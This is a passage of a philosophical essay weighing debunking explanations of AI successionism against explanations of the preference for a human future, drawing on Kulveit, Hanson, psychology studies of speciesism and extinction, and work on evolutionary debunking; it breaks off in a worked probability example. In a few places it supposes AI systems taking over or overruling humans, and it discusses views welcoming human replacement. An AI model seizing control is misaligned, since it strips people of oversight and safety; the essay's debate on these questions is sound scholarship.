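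The same paper found that many people think every creature should favour its own species, an idea similar to the philosopher Bernard Williams's defence of siding with humans. On this view, the aliens in *Should The Future Be Human?* would be right to side with each other, and we would be right to fight them off. People who hold this view don't seem to rank humans above other species. Other participants did see humans as superior in an absolute sense, and the status explanation fits them better.

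### Strangers made of metal

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar diagnosis to AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he asks why we are so willing to "other" AI systems, or treat them as an alien group. He thinks prejudice is probably part of the answer, because some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. He attributes the rest to fear of change, made worse by our ignorance of what future AI systems will be like.

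If he is right about prejudice, people who are biased against AI systems should also tend to be biased against other groups, as people who score high on the Speciesism Scale are. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Substratism*, which defines the term as giving AI systems less moral weight because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. In five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants, they developed a scale to measure substratism and compared people's scores with their other attitudes. Substratism was related only weakly, or not at all, to other prejudices and their underlying causes, but it was related to seeing AI as a threat.

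So the evidence about animals may not carry over to machines. A successionist who calls someone a speciesist relies on an analogy with racism that has some psychological support for animals but much less for AI. The link with threat is harder to interpret. Fear might make people dismissive of AI systems, or people who already dislike them might be quicker to see them as dangerous. And if the danger is real, a person who responds to it isn't being misled by an off-track process.

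One result suggests that loyalty to humans is the wrong explanation. *Word: substratism* (2026), a mailing-list post by O'Toole, quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the research. Participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same thoughts and the same capacity for pain. When forced to choose, they preferred to protect one flesh-and-blood human over roughly a thousand digital ones. They made the same trade-off for pigs, which loyalty to humans does not explain. The participants may be biased in favour of flesh, or they may not have believed that the copies could feel anything, despite what the researchers told them. Doubt about digital consciousness should not be treated as a prejudice, because evidence could support or refute it.

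### Fear of change

Hanson develops the other half of his diagnosis in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023). After four decades among futurists and their audiences, he has found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They can usually dismiss the description as science fiction, but chatbots have made that harder.

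Hanson supports this by arguing that fear of AI in particular makes little sense. Human cultures vary enormously, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, and they might be powerful enough to overrule us while we are still alive. Yet people worry far more about AI systems with alien values than about descendants with alien values. When he asked people why, most said that humans would still share more of what we value, but he thinks they couldn't say much about why that would be so.

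This last step is too quick. People often can't explain a belief that is well supported, and there are obvious reasons to expect that we would have more in common with human descendants than with AI, since they would have human bodies and human parents. One reader also pointed out that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two scenarios. Hanson partly allows for this. He says that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans, and that assuming AI systems to be far less aligned with us implies that human descendants are far less likely to kill us. But if those differences are real, fear of AI could be a response to them, and we wouldn't need fear of change to explain it.

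The explanation also predicts that people who worry about AI will dislike new technology in general. Another of Hanson's readers replied that he and his friends welcome new technologies, and that they worry about AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. That is only one reader, but Musk, who builds rockets and brain implants, also wanted the future to stay human.

The fear also may not be common enough to explain the preference. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hanson could reply that they haven't yet pictured the future clearly, as his theory would predict. But that would explain only how people would react to a vivid description of a machine future. Many people who have never felt the fear would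 still prefer humans to survive, just as a person can love her village without fearing that anyone will flood it.

### Self-interest

Perhaps people prefer a human future because they don't want to lose their own place. Richard Sutton hints at this when he warns humanity against feeling entitled because we were here first. Self-interested worries about AI are common. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports on an Anthropic survey in which Americans worried far more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue.

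Self-interest is a good explanation for why people oppose AI that would do their jobs, or a violent takeover next decade. It doesn't explain well why they would object to Derek Shiller's proposal, in which humans dwindle over many generations and nobody living is harmed, because they have no selfish reason to care who will be living in the galaxy a thousand years from now.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* looked at attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants didn't oppose them, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. This suggests their opposition comes from moral conviction rather than self-interest. A debunker might also cite this finding, since a view that no benefit could change may be a mere reflex. But people who think torture is wrong wouldn't change their minds on learning that it was profitable, and we don't usually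 count that against their view.

### What people think about extinction

Studies of extinction measure the pro-human attitude more directly. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 6.5% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The most popular reasons for considering it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, people considered extinction bad even when it involved no suffering.

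Only the last of these reasons is about people who are alive when it happens, and self-interest can't easily account for the other two, though people may have made up noble reasons for a selfish fear. The reason about progress also supports a human future less than it seems to, because machines that kept our science and art might preserve much of our progress without us.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, examined what makes extinction seem bad. They used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. People who care mainly about the victims should think the first step, from nobody dying to 80% dying, is the bigger loss. The second step, from 80% dying to everyone dying, should seem bigger to people who care mainly about humanity's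 future, because humanity could recover from the first catastrophe but not the second. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second step find extinction "uniquely bad".

In the British sample, only 23% of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order made that choice. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It rose to 77% when the researchers told them that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way, with no war or crime and far less suffering. In the American sample, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

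These shifts are a problem for any explanation that treats the attitude as a fixed instinct. People who were blindly loyal to the species would care about its survival whether the future was good or merely tolerable, but these participants' judgments depended on how good the future would be. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which we would not expect if that judgment were a thoughtless reaction.

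The researchers also ran a version about zebras. More people found extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans, by 44% to 23% in Britain and 35% to 19% in the United States. If people cared about the survival of a species out of loyalty to their own, the difference should have gone the other way. Schubert and colleagues think that when the victims are human, sympathy for them distracts people from the loss of the species. This sympathy is still a kind of favouritism, but it is for individuals who are about to die, so it gives people a reason to object to killing and much less reason to object to a peaceful decline.

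### Which attitude has the better-tested explanation?

Psychologists have studied the preference for humans in thousands of ordinary people, often registering their hypotheses in advance. Kulveit's explanation of successionism rests on a plausible mechanism and a set of quotations. The explanations of the pro-human attitude clearly have more evidence behind them.

But most of that evidence is about dogs, pigs and monkeys, and all the dilemmas were hypothetical. The tests also didn't generally favour the debunkers. The inborn preference was weak in children, bias against AI systems had little to do with other prejudices, and judgments about extinction changed when the imagined future was better. Nobody has put Kulveit's explanation through comparable tests, so it could still turn out to be the more accurate of the two.

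A debunking explanation of successionism would probably be easier to test than one of the preference for a human future. That preference is hard to trace to one cause because nearly everyone has it, and nearly everyone also has relatives, a culture, a fear of death and something to lose. Any one of these might be enough to produce the preference, and there are few people without it to compare with the rest. Successionists are rare, so a researcher could compare them with colleagues who do the same work but aren't successionists, and ask which group had been more distressed about AI risk before the successionists adopted their view.

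Critch guesses that between 1% and 10% of AI developers accept that machines will replace humanity, about the same as the share of ordinary people who call extinction good in Coleman's figures. This doesn't prove much, because the questions are so different and people who call extinction good may be thinking of the environment rather than AI. Still, if developers turned out to be no keener on the end of humanity than everyone else, there would be less reason to explain their views by guilt about building AI.

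The most useful experiment on the pro-human attitude would be a variation on Schubert's. The researchers described a wonderful future that would be lost if humans died out, but its inhabitants were always human. A follow-up study could tell half the participants that conscious machines would enjoy an equally wonderful future after our extinction. If far fewer of those participants found extinction uniquely bad, then most people who judge it that way want a good future and assume it would be human. If the number hardly changed, they want humans in that future, and a debunker would have to explain that preference.

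## Does the same argument discredit the people who use it?

Experiments like these could show where each attitude comes from, but they would settle little if debunking discredits everyone who uses it. Several readers raised this worry in the comments under *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Richard Ngo remarked that one could write much the same post about AI safety. He voted the post down, partly because he thinks it is bad form to psychologize your opponents before answering their arguments. C. S. Lewis had made the same complaint in the 1940s. Ngo wanted three posts instead: one about how sets of ideas spread, neutral enough for both sides to accept, one arguing that successionism is false, and only then one about why people believe it. He thought the AI safety camp had made a new weapon, while its opponents already had the cruder one of calling people who worry about AI neurotic.

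Ngo didn't write the matching post, but it is easy to imagine. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone gains a purpose, a circle of like-minded friends and a part in the most important story in history. Kulveit's claim that almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story fits a person trying to save humanity at least as well as a person trying to replace it. The reader who thought successionists often reason rigorously mentioned a similar explanation from the economist Tyler Cowen, who has suggested that part of the appeal of believing in AI risk is the feeling of having a secret, momentous insight. The reader thought this might explain a little about some people, but not why most careful people believe what they do, and took the same view of Kulveit's explanation. Neither explanation seemed more convincing than the other, unless you have already decided which belief is false.

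This reader also warned that explaining beliefs almost entirely by the relief they bring, and ignoring the possibility that people reached them by a reliable process, risks undermining nearly all belief. The warning fits one part of Kulveit's account, the claim that ideas that are good at spreading become common whether or not they are true. That claim applies to every widespread belief, including the belief that germs cause disease, so if it discredited successionism it would discredit all of them. Relief from guilt and dread is a much narrower cause, and can't explain why people believe that they will die or that the car needs a new clutch. Kulveit has to rely on this narrower explanation, so the warning is exaggerated.

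Kulveit told Ngo that he has similar concerns about what he calls the doom memeplex, the set of ideas around AI catastrophe, and that he had notes for a post about it but nothing close to a draft. He also said that describing how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He doesn't seem to notice how awkward this is for his own post on successionism. If such a description weakens true ideologies as well as false ones, a reader who loses faith in successionism after reading the post hasn't necessarily found a flaw in it. In Kahane's terms, the reader's new doubt would itself come from an off-track process.

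### Would the pro-human attitude pass Kulveit's test?

Kulveit replied to the other reader that successionism is an unusual case. Many ideas spread because they are useful. The rule that you stop at a red light is common because it prevents crashes, and parents and governments both teach it. Successionism, he said, doesn't directly help anyone predict what they will observe, change the physical world or solve a coordination problem (one where everyone does better by following the same rule). So its spread needs some other explanation.

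The pro-human attitude that the future should stay human doesn't help anyone predict events or build things either, but the same is true of the belief that pain is bad, and of values in general. Both sides also make factual predictions, which could turn out wrong. Richard Sutton predicts that the most intelligent things around will gain power, and the safety researcher predicts that we would lose control of them.

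Coordination is more promising for the pro-human side. A shared rule that humans come first would protect everyone who agrees to it, which might help governments agree on limits to AI development. Successionism offers no such protection to the people it would replace. So a defender of humanity could claim to pass Kulveit's test on coordination alone.

It would not help her much. Drivers would be just as safe if red meant go, so long as they all knew it. A rule that spreads because it coordinates people would have spread whether or not it matched any truth about value, so coordination may itself be an off-track process. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland 2019) uses this kind of explanation to debunk the belief that breaking a promise is wrong in itself. Communities whose members can make agreements are more likely to survive, so evolution would have favoured the belief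 even if it were false. Kulveit's test can show that an idea's spread is puzzling, but an idea that passes it may still have a debunking explanation.

Kulveit's readers also offered explanations for some pro-human ideas. One described "clankerism", a semi-ironic use of racist language against AI systems, and thought it had caught on mostly because of the absurdity of shutting out something that can't yet be wronged. Kulveit calls for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies", where viable means able to spread, and lists some counter-memes that he considers both viable and truth-tracking. Someone who adopts one of these ideas because everyone around him repeats it is in much the same position as the successionists Kulveit describes, even if the idea is true.

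### Where does the debunking stop?

An argument overgeneralizes if it would also discredit beliefs that its user wants to keep. Kahane therefore says that before debunkers cite an off-track influence on an opponent's belief, they must rule out that the same influence, or a similar one, shaped their own. His example is Peter Singer, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Singer suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Friedrich Nietzsche also thought that Christianity had distorted our morals, but he would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a prime example of the distortion.

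Cosker-Rowland reports that the philosopher Folke Tersman thinks this is a problem for local debunking in general, meaning any attempt to discredit some moral beliefs and spare the rest. Any moral view has many possible unflattering explanations. People might accept utilitarianism, for instance, because they overvalue simple theories and ignore differences between cases. Tersman says a debunker has to show that some intuitions have no such explanation, or only a poor one. Otherwise the argument leads to scepticism about all of morality. The philosopher Katia Vavova also doubts that a debunker can discredit all the beliefs he targets and no others.

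The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street each deliberately make the wider, global argument that natural selection shaped our values without regard to any independent truth about them. Darwin had earlier written that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Street finds such sweeping scepticism implausible and concludes instead that what is valuable depends on our own attitudes, not on an independent truth. Kahane says evolutionary explanations might undermine none of our beliefs about value, all of them, or only some. A local debunker needs them to undermine only some, but Kahane thinks that would probably still mean very many, including some of our most basic beliefs.

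This problem is especially serious for a successionist who attributes loyalty to humans to natural selection, because he needs values of his own. Dan Faggella hopes for AI systems with kinds of bliss we can't imagine, and Derek Shiller wants future lives to contain more well-being. Both rely on the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Kahane considers that belief one of the most obvious candidates for evolutionary debunking, since a disposition to treat pain as bad helped our ancestors avoid injury and death. The evolutionary explanation of loyalty to *all* humans is less direct, because natural selection doesn't generally favour helping the species as a whole. So the argument may undermine the successionist's own premise more than the loyalty he is criticising.

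He could avoid this by choosing a narrower explanation, such as a liking for hierarchy or a dislike of machine minds, since neither would undermine the belief that pleasure is valuable. But on current evidence, such explanations account for only part of the preference for humans.

Kulveit's explanation from relief is also narrow. It doesn't discredit most of his values, because hardly anyone adopts the belief that pain is bad to feel better. But it does apply to some of his allies. Many people who want a human future work at AI companies because they think it's better if the good guys build AI first, and Kulveit lists that belief among those that relieve the same tension. If bringing relief is enough to discredit a belief, these people should doubt their reasons for working there. Someone who wants a human future and has never worked in AI has much less reason to doubt her view, because she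 has no such tension to relieve.

### Partners in guilt

A person accused of tribal loyalty can also use overgeneralization in her defense. Suppose a successionist tells a mother that she wants humans to inherit the future only because such attachment helped her ancestors leave descendants. She can reply that the same is true of her love for her daughter. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have given this kind of explanation for the belief that we have stronger reasons to help our own children than to help strangers. Parents who believe this do more for their children, who are then more likely to survive and have children of their own, so the belief would have spread whether or not it was true. The mother could also cite the belief that pain is bad. She can argue that her loyalty to humans is no more discredited than these partners in guilt, which have the same kind of origin.

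The mother and the successionist can now agree that if loyalty to humans is discredited by its origin, so are a parent's special concern for her child and the belief that pain is bad. If the mother is surer that pain is bad than she is of the debunker's premises, she should conclude that the argument is mistaken somewhere and so doesn't discredit her loyalty to humans. If she is surer of the premises, she should give up all three attitudes, which is a much wider scepticism than doubting loyalty to humans alone.

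Most people would start their reply from the claim that pain is bad. Kahane considers a reply of this kind, that we know it's wrong to set fire to cats for fun and are more certain of this than of any premise of the global argument. But he cautions that our feeling of certainty might have a debunking explanation too.

This defence can also be made too easily. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses Derek Parfit's reply to Street. Parfit wrote that even if evolution caused us to believe that pain is bad and that we have strong reasons to promote our children's well-being, those beliefs are true, because pain *is* bad and we *do* have such reasons. Ronald Dworkin similarly asked why we shouldn't just count it as luck that our beliefs turned out right. Street objects that this assumes what is in question. Vavova agrees that there is something fishy about it, and compares it to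 a dogmatist dismissing all contrary evidence as misleading because he already knows he is right. Either camp could argue this way. A defender of humanity might say that evolution luckily made us love the beings who matter most, and an AI developer might say that his guilty conscience luckily led him to the truth about successors.

Loyalty to humans also shares its evolutionary origin with some disreputable attitudes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer quote two writers on evolution, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who argue that selection between groups favours "within-group niceness and between-group nastiness". If parental love and hostility to strangers both evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, the mother can't use their common origin to defend one without also defending the other. Nearly everyone thinks that parental love is justified and that hatred of foreigners isn't,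 so they must be distinguishing the two by something other than origin. The mother needs a first-order argument that caring about humanity is more like loving a child than like hating a foreigner. Pointing to other attitudes with the same origin can only answer the charge that origin *alone* discredits hers.

Successionists would have more trouble than defenders of pro-human attitudes in finding respectable beliefs with the same kind of origin as their own. Kulveit says that successionism spreads because it is comforting. Beliefs that people hold for comfort are standard examples of bad beliefs, so we don't usually defend one by pointing to another.

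The debunking explanations of successionist and pro-human attitudes therefore have different weaknesses. *Defending Moral Judgment* describes a "debunker's dilemma" for attempts to discredit large parts of morality: the debunker can find an influence that is substantial or one that is defective, but not one that is both. The order in which people read moral problems is a defective influence, but it changes too few of their judgments to make those judgments unjustified in general. Quick automatic rules of thumb explain far more of people's beliefs, but they aren't always defective. The dilemma fits the dispute over AI successors fairly well. A wish to escape guilt is plainly a bad guide to the value of such successors, but nobody has shown that it explains much of the belief in them. Attachment to one's own kind surely explains a lot of the wish for a human future, but the dispute is about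 whether that attachment is a bad guide.

### Rini's regress

Regina Rini objected in 2016 that a debunker can never finish the argument. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, explains the objection with an experiment in which Liao and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still hit the five if the one person weren't in the way. People's answers depended on whether they had read a different trolley problem first. If they hadn't learned anything relevant from the earlier problem, this seems to show that their answers don't track the moral truth.

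But that conclusion assumes that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads about it. Rini says that we know this only from other moral judgments, such as our unwillingness to call the same act wrong in one order and permissible in another. Those judgments also came from some psychological process. Since we have just found one such process to be faulty, we ought to check this one too. But checking it requires more moral judgments, whose origin we would then have to check as well. She compares this to finding out whether a cat can recognize spiders, which seems to require that we can recognize them ourselves.

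Both camps face this regress. A successionist who says that group loyalty doesn't track moral truth is relying on the judgment that group membership makes no moral difference. Kulveit could question the origin of that judgment, since he thinks people who grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement are receptive to it. Kulveit relies on the judgment that being comforting doesn't make a thought about AI successors more likely to be true. That judgment is hard to dispute, but his belief that successionists are just comforting themselves is also pleasant for people who fear them. Another commenter complained that almost everyone interested in how ideas spread is hoping for a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

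Yeo offers several ways out, and the simplest uses the cat. A spider is in one coloured box and a ball of dust is in another, but you don't know which is which. If the cat pounces on each box about half the time, you can conclude that it can't tell spiders from dust, even though you haven't identified the spider yourself. You only need to assume that the spider stays in its box. Similarly, if AI researchers switched from opposing succession to welcoming it whenever they changed employers, and switched back when they left, we could conclude that their verdicts were unreliable without knowing whether succession would be good. We would only need to assume that its value doesn't depend on who employs them.

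Yeo also argues that doubt about one judgment spreads only to judgments that resemble it in a relevant way. Other researchers have found that people's answers to a different trolley problem, in which someone pushes a person off a bridge, don't change with the order in which the cases are presented. A debunker can rely on those answers because they don't have the flaw in question. Requiring proof that they have no flaws at all would hold the debunker to a higher standard than we apply to any other argument.

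Even where doubt does spread, it may weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose something raises the justification for the debunker's premise by 0.1. Let D be the fraction of this increase that counts against the targeted judgment, S the fraction of the resulting doubt that spreads to the judgments behind the premise, and B the fraction of *that* doubt that carries over to the premise itself. After one trip round the loop, the net gain in justification is

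0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B).

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the loss is 0.035, and the premise keeps a gain of 0.065. The gain disappears only if all three fractions are 1, which would mean, among other things, that the judgments the debunker relies on are exactly as doubtful as the ones he attacks.

Yeo's last suggestion is that debunking can show a person a conflict between her own beliefs, so it needn't be an attack by an opponent. Someone who thinks that loyalty to a nation usually distorts moral judgment, but who trusts her own loyalty to humanity, has a conflict to resolve regardless of what Larry Page believes or how he came to believe it. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking works when we have more justification for the judgments it relies on than for the judgment it targets, provided that the justification for the former is also strong enough in itself. By that standard, the same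 argument might succeed with her and fail with someone who has never objected to patriotism.

### Good reason or mere possibility

Cosker-Rowland answers Rini more directly. The answer begins with the point that, contrary to a common account of what debunking shows, a belief can be justified even if we would have held it had it been false. Suppose a jury has eyewitness, fingerprint and DNA evidence against a defendant. If a vast conspiracy had framed him, the jury would have the same evidence and would wrongly believe him guilty. But the jurors are surely justified in believing he is guilty, because they have no good reason to think there was a conspiracy.

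Cosker-Rowland therefore replaces this account with a principle called Good Reason to Believe Unreliable. Suppose our justification for believing p is that p seems true to us. That justification is undermined if there is good reason to believe that some event or process X made p seem true, and if we should also believe that X would have made p seem true even if p were false.

Cosker-Rowland supports the principle with a case from Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). Blake signs up for an experiment in which she watches a short video and then reads data about whether virtual reality therapy helps with anxiety disorders, a topic she knows nothing about. The data convince her that it does. The experimenters later email her to explain that they were studying subliminal priming. Half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data,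 and everyone in that group came to believe what the cues suggested. The experimenters can't tell her which video she saw. Blake may have been in the other group and judged the data well, but she is no longer justified in believing that the therapy works. If the email had put her chance of having seen the cues at one in a thousand, she could have kept her belief largely unchanged.

Cosker-Rowland doesn't specify how good a good reason has to be, but suggests more than a 50% probability to readers who want a figure. Blake's chance of having seen the cues is above 50%, even though only half of the participants saw them, because she also knows that the data convinced her. Suppose there were 100 participants, and the data convinced all 50 who saw the cues and 20 of the 50 who didn't. Then 70 people were convinced, 50 of them had seen the cues, and Blake's chance of being one of those 50 is about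 71%. It would be only 50% if the data had convinced everyone in the other group as well, but then the cues would have made no difference to what people believed.

A local debunking argument then needs two premises about where judgments come from.

- *Debunking premise.* There is good reason to believe that an off-track process caused the judgments under attack.
- *Vindicatory premise.* There is no good reason to believe that an off-track process caused the judgments that the debunker wants to keep.

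If both are true, beliefs based on the judgments under attack are unjustified, and beliefs based on the others may still be justified.

Rini thinks debunkers have to show that their own judgments came from a process that tracks the truth. Cosker-Rowland says the vindicatory premise requires much less, only that debunkers have no good reason to think otherwise. They needn't justify this by appealing to another truth-tracking process, so the regress never starts. Similarly, if you learn that some of your perceptions are unreliable, you should question the others. But if you investigate and find that they don't obviously come from the same faulty process, and you have no other reason to distrust them, you can go on relying on them.

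Vavova shows why the standard can't be much higher. Suppose we could keep a belief only if we had good reason to think it true, independent of everything in question. We would then have to stop trusting our senses. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if someone questions all the senses together, we have nothing left to test them with. If we couldn't rely on our senses, we would also lose the theory of evolution and the debunking argument that relies on it.

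On this account, Tersman's worry that someone could invent an unflattering explanation for any moral view is also much weaker, because an explanation doesn't undermine a view until there is good reason to accept it. The same reasoning weakens Ngo's point about AI safety, if he meant that the two camps are in the same position merely because someone could write a matching post. But it also counts against the post Kulveit did write. Blake's experimenters knew how many people had seen the cues and what those people went on to believe. Kulveit's post is more like an email saying that hidden cues may have influenced some participants, with no figures and no comparison group. A successionist who reads it learns of a way he might have gone wrong, which is less than Blake learned.

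The vindicatory premise seems too lenient on beliefs that nobody has investigated. Successionism could meet Cosker-Rowland's condition just because so few people have looked for its causes. But Cosker-Rowland distinguishes lacking a reason to think a judgment off-track from having a reason to think it on track, so a successionist can't count the lack of research as support for the view.

### Schooling or priming?

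The children in the boat experiments by Wilks and colleagues are the closest thing to a comparison group for the pro-human attitude. They favoured humans over dogs much less than adults did, so something evidently changes between childhood and adulthood. A successionist might say that this change resembles the effect of Blake's hidden cues, with society priming everyone to put humans first. But it might equally resemble the effect of school, where people also come to believe many things they didn't believe at six.

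In a note, Cosker-Rowland imagines that you think vaccines don't work and that medical schools spread myths about them, while your friend Alex believes in vaccines only because she went to medical school. You can't undermine her belief by pointing this out, because your only reason for thinking medical school is a bad influence is your belief that vaccines don't work, which she doesn't share. Pointing out the influence of hidden cues can undermine Blake's belief, because we can all see that they have nothing to do with whether a therapy is effective, whatever we think of the therapy. Cosker-Rowland suggests adding to the principle the condition that we have good reason to think the influence is irrelevant, and that this reason is independent of the belief in dispute.

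Many accusations in this debate fail that condition. "You only favour humans because you grew up among them" undermines the attitude only if we learn nothing special about humans' value by growing up among them. Someone who thinks humans are uniquely valuable will say that she learned this by growing up among them. "You only welcome AI successors because you spend all day with AI researchers" has the same weakness, since a successionist can say that he learned what the technology might become by working with it.

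Relief from guilt meets the condition, because people on both sides can agree that a developer's bad conscience has no bearing on whether AI successors would be a good thing. A liking for being at the top of a hierarchy probably meets it too. It is less clear whether loyalty to one's own kind does, because some philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, think that being one of us is itself a reason to take someone's side. If they are right, a person who feels that loyalty is responding to a real reason, so a successionist can't debunk it just by assuming that they are wrong.

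### The same view from different origins

Cosker-Rowland continues the Blake case with Alice, who wasn't in the experiment and has never heard of it. She has read all the evidence on virtual reality therapy and concluded that it works. She and Blake believe the same thing, but the email gives Alice no reason to change her mind. Cosker-Rowland concludes that debunkers should sort judgments by how people reached them and their reasons for holding them, not by their content.

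People come to successionism, or to the wish for a human future, for different reasons, so an argument that debunks one person's view may not debunk another's. One woman may oppose AI successors because she is sure that machines can't feel, and she may be sure of that only because the thought of a metal mind repels her. If her repulsion is not a reliable guide to whether machines can feel, she loses her justification for both beliefs. Her neighbour may oppose AI successors because he thinks nobody has the right to make such a decision for everyone else, and his objection doesn't depend on whether machines can feel.

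This raises the problem of how finely to divide one process from another. Alice read the evidence and Blake saw a video, so their processes clearly differ. The processes behind moral judgments are harder to separate. McKay, in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that even careful moral reflection isn't independent of evolution, because it starts from a grasp of right and wrong that we evolved before we began to reflect. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, similarly denies that calm utilitarian reasoning is exempt, unless people can grasp some moral truths directly, without relying on an evolved moral faculty. If they are right, the neighbour's judgment about rights and the woman's repulsion share an evolutionary origin. But every successionist's judgments share it too, and an influence common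 to everyone gives us no reason to prefer one side.

To win by debunking, a camp therefore has to show that there is good reason to think an off-track process produced its opponents' judgments, and no comparable reason to think so of its own. Neither camp has yet shown this about the other as a whole. Individuals may find it easier to assess where their own judgments came from, since they can at least ask themselves what they believed before they took a job in AI, or before someone told them that their job was at risk.

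The answer will often be unclear. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is a reason to worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The sensible response is to check the belief again. A developer who suspects that guilt made him a successionist is probably in this position, and so is someone who suspects that she wants a human future mainly because she is afraid of being left behind. He might reread the arguments, still find them convincing and keep his view, while she finds that she had none and gives hers up, but the reverse is just as possible.

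## If both sides are debunked, what is left?

Rereading the arguments makes sense even for someone who distrusts his own motives, because his reasons for liking an argument don't change how good it is. In a 1941 essay excerpted by Futility Closet (2023), C. S. Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance, and that you want to know whether this is wishful thinking. Studying his psychology won't tell you. You have to work through the sum yourself, and there is no point in asking why he got it wrong unless you find that he did.

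Lewis coined "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to his error. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The theorem is true regardless of his father's sex. Lewis saw that either side of any dispute can argue this way, and he feared that together they would discredit reason itself.

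The bank example works because you can check the sum. Suppose Lewis refuses to show you his books, so you have only his word that he is rich. Then his psychology matters a good deal. If he has always thought he was rich, even when he was broke, his word is almost no evidence of his balance. Lewis goes too far when he says you can never reach any conclusion by examining his state of mind, because you can learn from it how far to trust him.

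A successionist who has thought about AI for twenty years likewise offers two kinds of evidence. The first is his arguments, which anyone can check. The second is the fact that a well-informed person came to this view, which is some evidence for people who can't check every argument themselves. A debunking explanation of why he holds the view removes the second kind of evidence but does not affect his arguments.

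Naming the cause of a belief doesn't always count against it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also his ground for it, so anyone who learns the cause has more reason to believe him. If he believed it only because he had always pictured Tom with a son, that would explain the belief equally well. People who knew this wouldn't rely on his word, but they wouldn't conclude that the baby was a girl either. So a belief's cause matters to other people mainly because it shows whether the believer was responding to any grounds. Lewis draws a similar distinction in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). He says that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason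 is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist tries to show that his opponent has causes and no reasons, while he himself has reasons and no causes.

### Parfit's exception

Derek Parfit applied much the same idea to evolution. Many people would rather have a great pain behind them than a smaller one still to come. Parfit thought this preference irrational and saw an obvious evolutionary explanation for it. But in a passage Kahane quotes, he calls the fact that an attitude has such an explanation "neutral", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified. He allows one exception. The explanation does undermine the argument that the preference must be justified because we all have it, since we would all have it even if it were unjustified.

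The exception matters more to the pro-human side, because far more people share its view. A defender of humanity who says that so many people can't be wrong uses the argument Parfit rejects, and a good evolutionary explanation would weaken it. If she instead argues that nobody may kill us to make room for machines, the explanation doesn't change the strength of her argument.

Kahane thinks Parfit's remark is too weak. If our only reason to believe an attitude is justified was an intuition, and evolution explains that intuition, he doesn't think the question is still open.

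An argument survives debunking only if its premises do. Derek Shiller's case for replacement needs the premise that the end of humanity would be a small loss. Scott Alexander's case for fighting off the aliens needs the premise that living people have a right to their lives. An explanation that discredited the intuition behind either premise would discredit the argument too. But such explanations usually apply to only some of an argument's premises. The need to relieve guilt about building AI might explain why a developer finds the loss of humanity small, but not why he thinks we shouldn't ruin the lives of future generations. Shiller's argument begins with that second belief, which most of his opponents share. Debunking also leaves factual questions open, such as whether machines can be conscious and whether powerful ones would treat us decently.

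### A worked example

An invented example shows what happens when people's belief in either side no longer counts as evidence for it. A woman wants to know whether it would be good or acceptable for AI systems to replace humans. Considering only the first-order arguments, she puts the odds that it would be at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. These odds are her prior, the starting point before new evidence, and they include any benefit of the doubt she thinks one side deserves.

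Then she finds out what other people think. There are few successionists, but some of them are well informed, and she judges that their testimony is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. So it multiplies her odds by 3. The opponents are far more numerous, and their testimony divides her odds by 6. Counting everyone, she gets

1/4 × 3 × 1/6 = 1/8,

or odds of 1 to 8, which is a probability of about 0.11.

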